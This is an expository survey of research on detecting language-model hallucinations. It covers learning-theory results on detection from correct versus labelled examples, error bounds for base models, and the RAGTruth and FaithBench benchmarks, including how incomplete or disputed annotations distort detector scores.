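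The researchers trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each model in turn. On RAGTruth, it averaged an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities alone and 0.514 for a probe on the activations. The probe's low score is unsurprising because its weights were fitted to other models. When both the models and the datasets were new, LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. It did worse than token probabilities on one of the ten new test sets, which had answers by Phi-4-mini. At an AUROC of 0.677, LEMON would rank a sound token as more suspicious than a hallucinated one about a third of the time.

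## A proof that correct examples alone are not enough

The probes in the previous section learned from labelled examples of both correct text and hallucinations. Correct text is plentiful, but labelled hallucinations are expensive to collect. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) proved that in most settings no detector can be guaranteed to succeed if it learns from correct statements alone, and that adding labelled false statements makes detection possible. Both results apply to an idealized detector with unlimited time.

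### The detection game

The proofs describe a game against an adversary, an imagined opponent who makes the task as hard as the rules allow. Every possible statement is either true or false. *K* is the set of true statements, and *G* is the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*.

1. The detector knows a list of candidate sets, each one a version of what might be true. The adversary secretly picks one of them as *K*.
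2. The adversary shows the detector members of *K* one at a time, in any order. Every member must appear eventually.
3. After each example, the detector may ask whether particular statements belong to *G* or to any of the candidate sets.
4. The detector then gives its verdict on whether *G* lies entirely inside *K*.

The detector wins if, after some point, all its verdicts are correct, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point. It has to win for every *K* on the list, every *G* and every order of examples. The list can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its candidates can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

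The game adapts one that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, partly to model how children learn a language from hearing mostly correct sentences. Gold's learner sees the same kind of examples but has to work out which candidate is *K*, a task called identification in the limit. Karbasi and colleagues first prove that, for any countable list of candidates, detection is possible if and only if identification is possible.

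One half of the proof turns a learner into a detector. At step *t*, the detector takes the learner's current guess at *K* and checks the first *t* statements in a fixed ordering of all statements. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in *G* but not in the guess. Once the guess is right, the detector raises no more false alarms. If *G* contains a false statement, that statement has some position in the ordering, say the 5,000th, so the detector will reach it.

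The other half of the proof turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each candidate set as if it were a model's output. It discards candidates that lack a statement already shown to be true, runs the detector on the others and guesses the first one that passes.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers in place of statements. The candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Suppose the adversary picks the multiples of 6 and gives 12 as the first example, which leaves the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 as possibilities. The next example, 18, rules out the multiples of 4 and 12. No further example can rule out the multiples of 1, 2 or 3, because every multiple of 6 belongs to all three sets. The detector can rule them out, since each contains numbers outside *K*.

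### Which collections can be identified

A learner that guesses too small a set will eventually see an example that proves it wrong. If it guesses too large a set, no correct example will ever contradict it. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that a list of candidates must meet for a learner to avoid this trap. Each candidate *L<sub>i</sub>* needs a "tell-tale", a finite set *T<sub>i</sub>* of its own members such that

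$$T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i \quad \text{holds for no candidate } L_j$$

In words, no candidate that contains the whole tell-tale is a smaller set inside *L<sub>i</sub>*. A learner that has seen the tell-tale can therefore guess *L<sub>i</sub>* without risking that the true set is a smaller one inside it.

The collection of multiples meets this condition, although Karbasi and colleagues treat it as one that fails. The tell-tale for the multiples of 6 is just the number 6, because the only other candidates that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, which are all larger sets. The same argument works for any other number. In the lecture notes *Learning from positive presentations*, Yamamoto proves that the collection can be identified and gives a simple learner that guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. Shown 72, 48 and 60, it guesses 72, then 24, then 12.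 If *K* is the multiples of 12, then 12 itself must eventually appear, and the guess stays at 12 from then on. A detector for this collection could therefore learn from correct examples alone. The theorem still holds, because the mistake is only in the illustration.

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a simple collection that does fail. Its candidates are the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. In terms of statements, this is like an endless encyclopedia with numbered entries, at most one of which is false. The set of all entries has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of entries, some candidate contains them all but leaves out another entry.

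Now take a model that can produce every entry, so that it hallucinates only if one of them is false. Their argument against learners also defeats any detector here:

1. The adversary shows the entries in order but skips entry 1. If this went on forever, entry 1 would be the false one, so the detector must at some point report a hallucination.
2. The adversary then shows entry 1 and starts skipping a different entry that it has not yet shown. The detector must eventually report a hallucination again.
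3. The adversary repeats this forever.

Every skipped entry eventually appears, so all the entries are true and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely many times. If it ever stopped, the adversary could skip the current entry forever, and the detector would miss a real hallucination.

Allowing the learner several guesses at once doesn't help much. Charikar and colleagues show that two guesses are enough for this collection: "every entry is true" and "every entry is true except the earliest one not yet shown". Eventually, one of the two is always right. But a model that produces every entry hallucinates only if the second guess is right, and the detector could not determine which guess that is.

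Charikar and colleagues show that identification can also fail when examples are drawn at random, rather than in an order the adversary controls. If a collection can be identified in the limit, a learner can make the chance of a wrong guess fall exponentially as examples accumulate. If it cannot, no learner can guarantee that this chance shrinks to zero. These results are about identification, and Karbasi and colleagues proved its equivalence to detection only for the game with an adversary.

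Identification is always possible when the list of candidates is finite. It is impossible for many standard infinite collections, including the regular languages, the sets of strings that simple pattern-matching machines can recognize.

Producing true statements is easier than checking a model for false ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proved that for every countable collection, an algorithm shown only correct examples can eventually produce new correct statements without further errors. In the encyclopedia, it could always pick an entry with a higher number than any it has seen or produced, and it would be wrong at most once. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) found that a safety requirement removes this advantage, because safe generation is at least as hard as ordinary identification.

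### What labelled falsehoods add

In the second version of the game, the adversary has to show every possible statement, true and false, each with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is then possible for every countable collection. The detector checks whether the model can produce each statement labeled "false". It reports no hallucination until it finds one the model can produce, and reports a hallucination from then on.

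If the model never hallucinates, the detector is right from the start. Otherwise, a false statement that the model can produce will eventually appear with its label, and the detector will be right from then on. In the encyclopedia, however many true entries the detector has seen, it cannot tell whether a missing entry is false or has not come up yet, but a single entry labelled "false" settles the question.

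The detector ignores the statements labelled "true" and the list of candidates, and it does not learn what false statements have in common. It checks an endless list of labelled falsehoods and catches a model only if the list includes one that the model can produce. Probes trained on labelled errors are supposed to recognize errors that nobody has labelled, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

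### What follows for real detectors

Neither theorem is about whether a particular answer is wrong. For a single statement, a player can easily win the first game with correct examples alone by calling the statement false until it appears among them. This works because every true statement eventually appears and false ones never do. The rule is useless in practice because it calls every true statement false until an example shows it.

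The same method works for any model that can produce only finitely many statements. The detector reports a hallucination until all of them have appeared among the true ones. Real models have a maximum output length, so they can write only finitely many texts, and the impossibility result does not strictly apply to them. But the number of possible texts is enormous, and waiting for every true one to appear would take far too long for the method to be practical.

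The first theorem doesn't conflict with the success of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which use no labelled errors. Those methods only have to do better than chance, while the detector in the game has to eventually be right about the whole model and stay right. They also use information that the game leaves out. The detector can check whether the model is able to produce a statement, but not how often it does. Semantic entropy relies mainly on how often each answer comes up.

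Several other simplifications matter for anyone planning to collect labels:

- The game has no prompts. "It opened in 1890" is true of the Forth Bridge and false of many other bridges, so its truth depends on the question.
- Every statement is either true or false. Vague, disputed and partly true statements have no place in the game.
- The labels are always right. If a true statement that the model can produce arrives with the label "false", the simple detector will accuse the model forever. Human labels do contain mistakes.
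- The verdict is yes or no. A model that can produce one false statement gets the same verdict as one that is usually wrong.

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, how much computation detection takes, and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong. They describe experts providing the labels, but the proof only requires the labels to be correct, so a program that checks arithmetic could supply some of them.

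They also present the second theorem as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. The theorem supports this method only loosely, because it assumes a correct label on each statement. People giving feedback often compare two answers instead, and the answer they prefer can still contain a false statement.

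Another open question is whether a detector could tell if the density of hallucinations is above some threshold. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study a related question about generating text. They measure the share of steps at which an algorithm produces something incorrect, as the number of steps grows without limit. An algorithm that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making errors, but its long-run error rate is zero. They prove that for some collections, an algorithm can achieve a rate of zero, but no algorithm can make only finitely many errors. These collections are too large to be numbered, so the theorems of Karbasi and colleagues do not cover them.

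Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can produce incorrect statements at a low rate per step even when they make up a large share of its distinct statements, if it repeats its correct statements more often. Any measure of density would have to specify whether it counts every step or only distinct statements.

### Errors in writing and errors in judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect generation to classification in a different way. They consider a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be a useful assistant. They assume its training text has no errors and ask how often it must still produce false statements.

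They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Then they turn the model into a classifier that calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The test for this classifier is half valid texts, drawn as in training, and half errors picked uniformly at random. Its share of wrong answers is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The share of errors in what the model writes, err, then satisfies

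$$\text{err} \ \geq\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text. Ordinary training on text prediction tends to keep δ small.

Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 statements that give a certain person's birthday, so *V* has one member and *E* has 364. A model with no information about this person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only on the valid half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. By the inequality, err is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

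A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always gives the date, δ for this model is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also explains that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

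The argument also gives a rough estimate of the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of this result and concludes that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucinations once a model produces something new.

The inequality sets a minimum for the model's errors but does not limit how well an outside detector can do. Here err<sub>iiv</sub> is the error rate of a classifier made from the model's own probabilities, and a detector with access to birth records could do much better. A low err<sub>iiv</sub> also would not show that the model's real errors are easy to spot, because the test uses random errors and the model's own mistakes may be more convincing.

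The results are also compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof that error-free generation is possible in the limit. Their algorithm is allowed to leave out nearly all true statements, while a base model learns to match the whole range of its training text.

In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the work by Kalai and colleagues as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It adds an experiment with a simple detector that needs no labels. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they were not. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would therefore reject the detector.

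## Marking unsupported words in answers based on documents: RAGTruth

The adversary in the second theorem labels every falsehood correctly, but human annotators have to find falsehoods by reading. RAGTruth, which Dubanowska and colleagues used to test probes, is a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses based on supplied documents. Annotators marked the words in each response that the documents contradict or do not support. Later reviewers concluded that the annotators had missed many errors.

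In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to study errors that models make without being induced to. Most earlier collections relied on induced hallucinations, which are easy to produce but can differ substantially from natural ones. Natural errors take more work to collect because annotators also have to read the responses that turn out to have no errors.

### From prompt to marked span

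The researchers assembled 2,965 inputs for three tasks:

- **Question answering (989 inputs).** These are everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection based on web searches, each with three retrieved passages. The prompt told the model to answer strictly from the passages, or to reply that it could not.
- **Data-to-text writing (1,033 inputs).** Each input is a Yelp record for a restaurant or nightlife business, with fields such as outdoor seating and Wi-Fi, plus up to three customer reviews. The model had to write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words without making anything up.
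- **News summarization (943 inputs).** These are articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, along with more recent news.

Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) each responded once to every input, which gave 17,790 responses.

The annotators came from a professional vendor and earned $25 an hour. All had a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. They saw the source and all six responses to it on one page, marked each hallucinated span and assigned it to one of four types.

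| Type | In the source | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road | A team "airlifted" them |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant itself is always crowded | It is in "a crowded area" |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | It says to stir in "cooked onions" |

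A reader can verify an evident conflict without much context, while a subtle conflict changes the meaning or severity of what the source says. Subtle baseless information includes inferred details and sentiments. The line between evident and subtle is not always clear. One review praised a restaurant's happy hour, and the model added that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues list this as subtle, though it seems as plainly invented as the delivery service.

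One of the questions was how to prepare for an ultrasound. A retrieved passage recommended having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 to get good pictures, and added that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model applied "best" to the wrong range, suggesting an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotation marks this phrase as an evident conflict and quotes the narrower range as the reason. Both numbers appear in the passage, so a reader who checked only the numbers would miss the error.

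Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. These percentages are not corrected for chance. If each annotator flagged 43% of responses, the share flagged in the final labels, they would agree on 51% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.83. Agreement on spans is harder to interpret, because Niu and colleagues do not explain how closely two spans had to match to count as agreement.

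### Rules for contentious cases

Models often add details that are not in the source but may well be true, such as the name of a local officer or that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues counted these as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong and RAG applications usually forbid unsupported ones. The annotators gave such spans an extra tag, "implicit_true", so that anyone who cares only about factual correctness can leave them out. The tag covers 13.5% of marked spans overall, but 29% in answers to questions and 8% in summaries.

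Another rule covers empty fields in the Yelp records. The prompts did not explain what "null" meant, and when a field such as Wi-Fi was "null", some models wrote that the restaurant had no Wi-Fi. The records normally express a negative as "False" or "No", so Niu and colleagues treated null as "unknown". They counted these statements as evident baseless information and tagged them "due_to_null".

The null rule strongly affects how GPT-4 compares with GPT-3.5. In the business overviews, annotators marked 354 spans in GPT-4's text and 384 in GPT-3.5's. Null values account for 209 of GPT-4's spans and 69 of GPT-3.5's. Without them, GPT-4 has 145 spans and GPT-3.5 has 315.

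### Hallucination rates by task, model and length

The annotators marked 14,289 spans, and 43.1% of responses contained at least one. The rate was 68.6% for data-to-text writing, compared with 29.1% for question answering and about 30% for summaries. The table gives the share of responses with at least one marked span, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
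|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |

All six models have long been superseded, so these rates are out of date. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, runs a leaderboard that tests models on the same three kinds of task, as it explains in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

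Data-to-text writing accounts for 65% of the marked spans. Niu and colleagues attribute many of these to inconsistent handling of the structured records, especially times and attributes. Because of this difference between tasks, a rule that flags every data-to-text output scored almost as well as a leading detector. The problem arises when later researchers pool the tasks into one score. Dubanowska and colleagues do not blame the dataset for it, since Niu and colleagues reported their results separately for each task.

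Baseless information was much more common than conflict with the source, especially in answers to questions. Larger Llama 2 models hallucinated less when answering questions and summarizing. But in the business overviews, the middle-sized model did worst, with 1.53 marked spans per 100 words, compared with 1.27 for the smallest and 1.15 for the largest.

Longer responses contained more hallucinations. Niu and colleagues sorted the answers to questions by length and split them into three equal groups. Answers in the shortest group, of up to 93 words, averaged 0.21 marked spans each. Answers in the longest group, of 138 to 257 words, averaged 0.87. Most of this rise probably comes from longer answers having more words that could be wrong. If the typical length in each group is near the midpoint of its range, both groups have roughly 0.4 spans per 100 words. The groups also contain different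 mixes of models. The published figures imply that Llama-2-7B's answers averaged about 170 words and GPT-4's about 85, and Llama-2-7B made about ten times as many errors per word.

The number of marked spans clearly rose with source length only in summaries, which averaged 0.29 spans for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. Hallucinations in answers and summaries tended to come near the end. Business overviews had relatively more in the first half, often in statements about the business's attributes.

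### Detectors tested on the original labels

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, with 2,700 responses, as a test set. They used the rest to train Llama-2-13B to list the hallucinated spans in a response. The detector reached an F1 score of 78.7 out of 100 at identifying hallucinated responses, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4 Turbo working from written instructions. The F1 scores for locating the hallucinated text, calculated character by character, were 52.7 for the detector and 28.3 for GPT-4 Turbo.

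GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the trained detector because its precision was low. It flagged 97.9% of the responses that the annotators had marked, but only 46.9% of its flags were correct according to the labels. For individual characters, its precision was 18.4%. The trained detector had the advantage of having learned from the same annotators' labels what they tended to mark. Even so, it found only 2.5% of the text marked as subtle conflict, compared with 56% of the text marked as evident baseless information.

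Niu and colleagues took GPT-4 Turbo's low precision to mean that it often flagged supported text, but the annotators may have missed unsupported words in some of that text. Such misses could also affect later work, because researchers still rely on RAGTruth. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on it, and *CORTEX* (2026) identified no other public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough for testing detectors token by token.

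### What re-checking found

Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) is a new set of labels for 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth's test set. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed the responses independently, and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

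That tenfold rise may not apply to the rest of the collection, because this subset may have started with unusually few marks. Its original labels had 0.21 spans per response, about half the average for all of RAGTruth's answers and summaries. Blue Guardrails also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a hallucination detector. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports that this detector judged 94.4% of responses correctly on the company's own medical benchmark, compared with 54% to 62% for six other tools.

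Yu and colleagues made a broader check, called RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 responses from the test set and includes all three tasks. It had two stages:

1. A language model audited every response and flagged those where its judgement differed from the original labels. Where the two matched, the original labels stayed. The researchers inspected 70 of the matching cases and found more than 98% of them correct.
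2. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed the 1,546 flagged responses, about 58% of the total, and settled their differences by discussion. Fewer than 0.5% of the reviewed cases remained in dispute.

The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the old ones and 3.1 times as many spans. In 676 responses, a quarter of the total, the original annotators had marked nothing and the reviewers marked at least one span. This could not be seen from the agreement between the original annotators, which was high.

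Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans by the kind of error. Four kinds account for about 90% of them.

| Kind of missed error | Share of new spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 38.6% | The source says Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The response calls it "a common route" for joining a terrorist group. |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25.4% | An illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. The response says 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
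| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The source says a fraternity suing a magazine would need to establish damages. The response says it "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% | The source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe". The response calls him "John Doe". |

These errors are easy to miss. "John Doe" is the usual placeholder name, so it looks more correct than the name in the source. The workload may also have caused annotators to miss errors. An average page had a source of about 380 words and six responses of about 130 words each, and two annotators had to label each of the 2,965 pages.

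### How missing labels distort a detector's score

Suppose a detector flags 100 spans and 90 of them are real errors, so its true precision is 90%. If the annotators labelled only half of those 90, the other 45 count as false alarms, along with the 10 flags that really were wrong. Measured precision is then 45%.

Missing labels can also change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose the responses contain 120 real errors and the annotators labelled 60 of them. The first detector found 45 of those 60. A second, more cautious detector flags only 50 spans, which are the same 45 labelled errors and 5 false alarms. It finds none of the 60 unlabelled errors.

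| Detector | Real errors found | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, 100 flags | 90 of 120 | 45% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Cautious, 50 flags | 45 of 120 | 90% | 75% | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The cautious detector appears much better, although it finds half as many errors. Training on incomplete labels tends to produce cautious detectors, because it penalizes them for flagging errors that the annotators overlooked.

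This distortion may have affected GPT-4 Turbo's result in the original test. Human annotators marked hallucinations in 943 of the 2,700 test responses, while GPT-4 Turbo's published scores imply that it flagged about 1,970. If the true number of hallucinated responses is 1.68 times the human count, or close to 1,600, then up to about 80% of GPT-4 Turbo's flags could have been correct, rather than 47%.

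In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) also found low precision. They split 916 RAGTruth responses into claims and had a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, check each claim against the source. They could match 6,921 of the claims to positions in the original text. The model flagged 85.8% of the claims that overlapped a human mark, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged overlapped one.

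Mulakkayala and colleagues also asked three LLM judges whether each of the 916 responses was hallucinated, including 176 in which the original annotators had marked nothing. The judges called 74%, 78% and 98% of those 176 hallucinated. The 98% figure is weak evidence, because that judge called nearly everything hallucinated. A trained detector had also already flagged the responses, so they were not typical. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether the annotators missed errors or the models flagged sound text. Their system for repairing responses edited 83.5% of the 176, so it was either correcting errors the annotators had missed or damaging good answers.

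### Detector scores on the new labels

Yu and colleagues tested their own detector, RT4CHART, and four others on both sets of new labels. RT4CHART splits a response into claims and has a language model compare each claim with overlapping sections of the source, then with the whole source. A response counts as hallucinated if any claim is contradicted or baseless. *LettuceDetect* (2025) is a smaller model trained on RAGTruth's original labels to mark hallucinated tokens. Vectara's detector scores each response for consistency with the source. Yu and colleagues adapted SelfCheckGPT so that its samples drew on the same source as the response.

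| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth++ F1 | Enhance precision | Enhance recall | Enhance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Vectara | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

On these labels, the older detectors rarely raise false alarms but miss many hallucinated responses. Counted by character, 91% of the text LettuceDetect marked in RAGTruth++ was hallucinated, but like the cautious detector in the example, it missed most of the hallucinated text, finding only 13.5%. RT4CHART found 34%, but only 51% of the text it marked was hallucinated, partly because it marks whole sentences when only a few words are wrong.

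Hallucinated responses are so common in RAGTruth-Enhance that they inflate its F1 scores. Mulakkayala and colleagues put their share of the test set at 34.9% under the original labels, and a 1.68-fold rise brings it to about 59% in RAGTruth-Enhance. A rule that flags every response would then have an F1 score of about 0.74, higher than the score of every detector in the table except RT4CHART. When Yu and colleagues ran RT4CHART with a different language model, GLM-4.7, recall on RAGTruth-Enhance rose to 0.99 but precision fell to 0.66, not far above the 0.59 precision of flagging every response.

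### How far to trust the new labels

A model selected the responses that the reviewers of RAGTruth-Enhance saw, so any error that both the model and the original annotators missed is still unmarked. The check of 70 matching cases suggests that few such errors remain, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of several percent among the 1,129 responses that nobody reviewed.

Language models are more likely to flag too much text than too little on this task. Bar-Shalom and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B label new responses under RAGTruth's instructions, then audited 90 of the labeled responses. Clear misses were rare, but the model often flagged supported text. It marked "Cheese (optional)" in an answer based on a recipe that includes cheese, and it marked a restaurant's location in Santa Barbara although the record listed the city. A model like this would send reviewers most of the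 real errors, along with many false alarms.

It is less clear whether the reviewers rejected enough of these. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of responses the model flagged and the number whose labels differ from the original. If both figures are accurate, the reviewers changed the labels on every response the model flagged. This is plausible for the 870 that already had marks, since two readers seldom mark exactly the same words. For the other 676, which had no marks, it would mean that the reviewers agreed every time that the response contained an error. People who check a model's suggestions can drift into accepting them, and the low rate of unresolved disputes does not rule this out, because it counts only disputes that remained after discussion.

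RT4CHART's results are consistent with this concern. In a separate test on RAGTruth-Enhance, its recall was 0.89 on answers and 0.83 on summaries. On RAGTruth++, which covers the same two tasks, it was 0.72. RT4CHART may find more of the errors in RAGTruth-Enhance because a similar language model helped select them, although the RAGTruth++ responses could also be harder.

The new labels may also follow a stricter rule about inference. Yu and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful unless the source supports it, and 56% of the new spans are generalizations or inferences stated as fact. Readers can reasonably disagree about some of these. For example, if Turkey is the easiest way into Syria, many would accept that it is a common route. The original rules were unclear on this point. They list "inferred details" as a type of baseless information, but Niu and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 Turbo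 exempt anything that can be "inferred from" the source.

A stricter rule does not explain the other errors. "John Doe" and the 100 passengers are wrong under any reading of the instructions. The reviewers added 1,186 spans for numerical, logical and prior-knowledge errors. If they deleted few of the original spans, these responses started with roughly 1,700, so these additions alone would raise the total by about 70%. RAGTruth++, which came from a separate team, is further evidence of many missed errors. The original labels are clearly incomplete, though the 1.68-fold figure could be too high. Neither re-check used the other common safeguards, such as a majority vote among several annotators on every sentence, as in Chen and colleagues' work, or review by subject experts, as in some medical projects.

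In the original labels, the presence of a mark is more reliable than its absence. LettuceDetect was trained on those labels, and more than 90% of the responses it flags contain a hallucination under either set of new labels. Precision measured on the original labels is therefore probably too low, especially for detectors that flag a lot. Recall is probably too high, because the errors the annotators missed are likely to be harder for detectors to find too.

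## When annotators disagree: FaithBench and Mu-SHROOM

RAGTruth settled large disagreements between annotators with a third review. Two projects from 2025 kept some of the disagreement instead. FaithBench has separate labels for borderline statements, and Mu-SHROOM records the share of annotators who marked each piece of text.

### FaithBench's labels for borderline statements

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 750 summaries from ten models, each of which summarized the same 75 short passages. The models came from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and newer versions have since replaced them. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, looked for anything in the summaries that the passage did not plainly support and gave it one of these labels. The examples come from the annotators' instructions.

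| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Absent from the passage, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it | President Biden visited Japan | "Joe Biden" was in Japan |
| Questionable | People may differ on whether it is a hallucination | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was "almost 3 hours" late |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicts the passage | I ate the pizza | I "tossed away" the pizza |
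| Unwanted, extrinsic | Not in the passage, not inferable from it and not factual | I ordered a pizza | The pizza is "yummy" |

In the Forth Bridge answer, the World Heritage listing would be benign and the Telford claim unwanted. RAGTruth's rules count both as hallucinations.

Annotators also wrote a note explaining each label and, where they could, linked the span to related words in the passage. Their software helped by highlighting the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to the span.

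To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues took the worst label each annotator had used in a summary as that annotator's label for the whole summary. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

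Agreement was lowest when the comparison included "questionable", which is unsurprising for a label meant for statements that people dispute. Even these figures probably overstate how much the annotators agreed independently, because they appear to describe the labels after discussion. The annotators first worked alone, and agreement in that round could be as low as 0. They then discussed their differences, which raised agreement considerably, though anyone who felt confident could keep a label.

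The borderline labels also affect which models look best. The table gives the share of each model's 75 summaries that count as hallucinated under three rules.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 67% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 79% | 85% |

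Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of the ten models on unwanted hallucinations but came seventh when benign ones counted too, because a fifth of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. Small differences between models mean little, since GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, are only three summaries apart in the first column.

### Why detectors scored near 50%

Bao and colleagues tested 20 detectors and prompts on FaithBench, counting both unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing scores 50%. Scores ranged from 48.7% to 62.3%, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached 56.2%. RAGAS, a tool that used GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, scored highest, but it fell to 50.0% when scored on individual sentences.

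These scores are low largely because of how the researchers chose the summaries. They ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When five detectors split three to two, at least two are wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary is at most 60%. With a four-to-one split, it is at most 80%.

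Suppose a detector checks 1,000 ordinary summaries, and other detectors disagree about 100 of them. If the first detector is right on 95% of the undisputed summaries and half of the disputed ones, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. Its accuracy would be only 50% on a test built from the disputed summaries alone.

Some of the passages were also easy to misread. One describes "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary wrongly put the song on the album. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors hold only for challenging samples. The selection also leaves out most errors that all five detectors missed, because the detectors agreed about those.

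For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector classified as consistent, so disputes over borderline labels do not explain most of the detectors' mistakes.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* later reported a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for o3-mini, which had scored about 58% to 59% in the original test. The higher score was obtained with FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge how people labelled other summaries of the same passage. FaithJudge needs human labels for each passage, so the gain would not carry over to passages that nobody has labelled.

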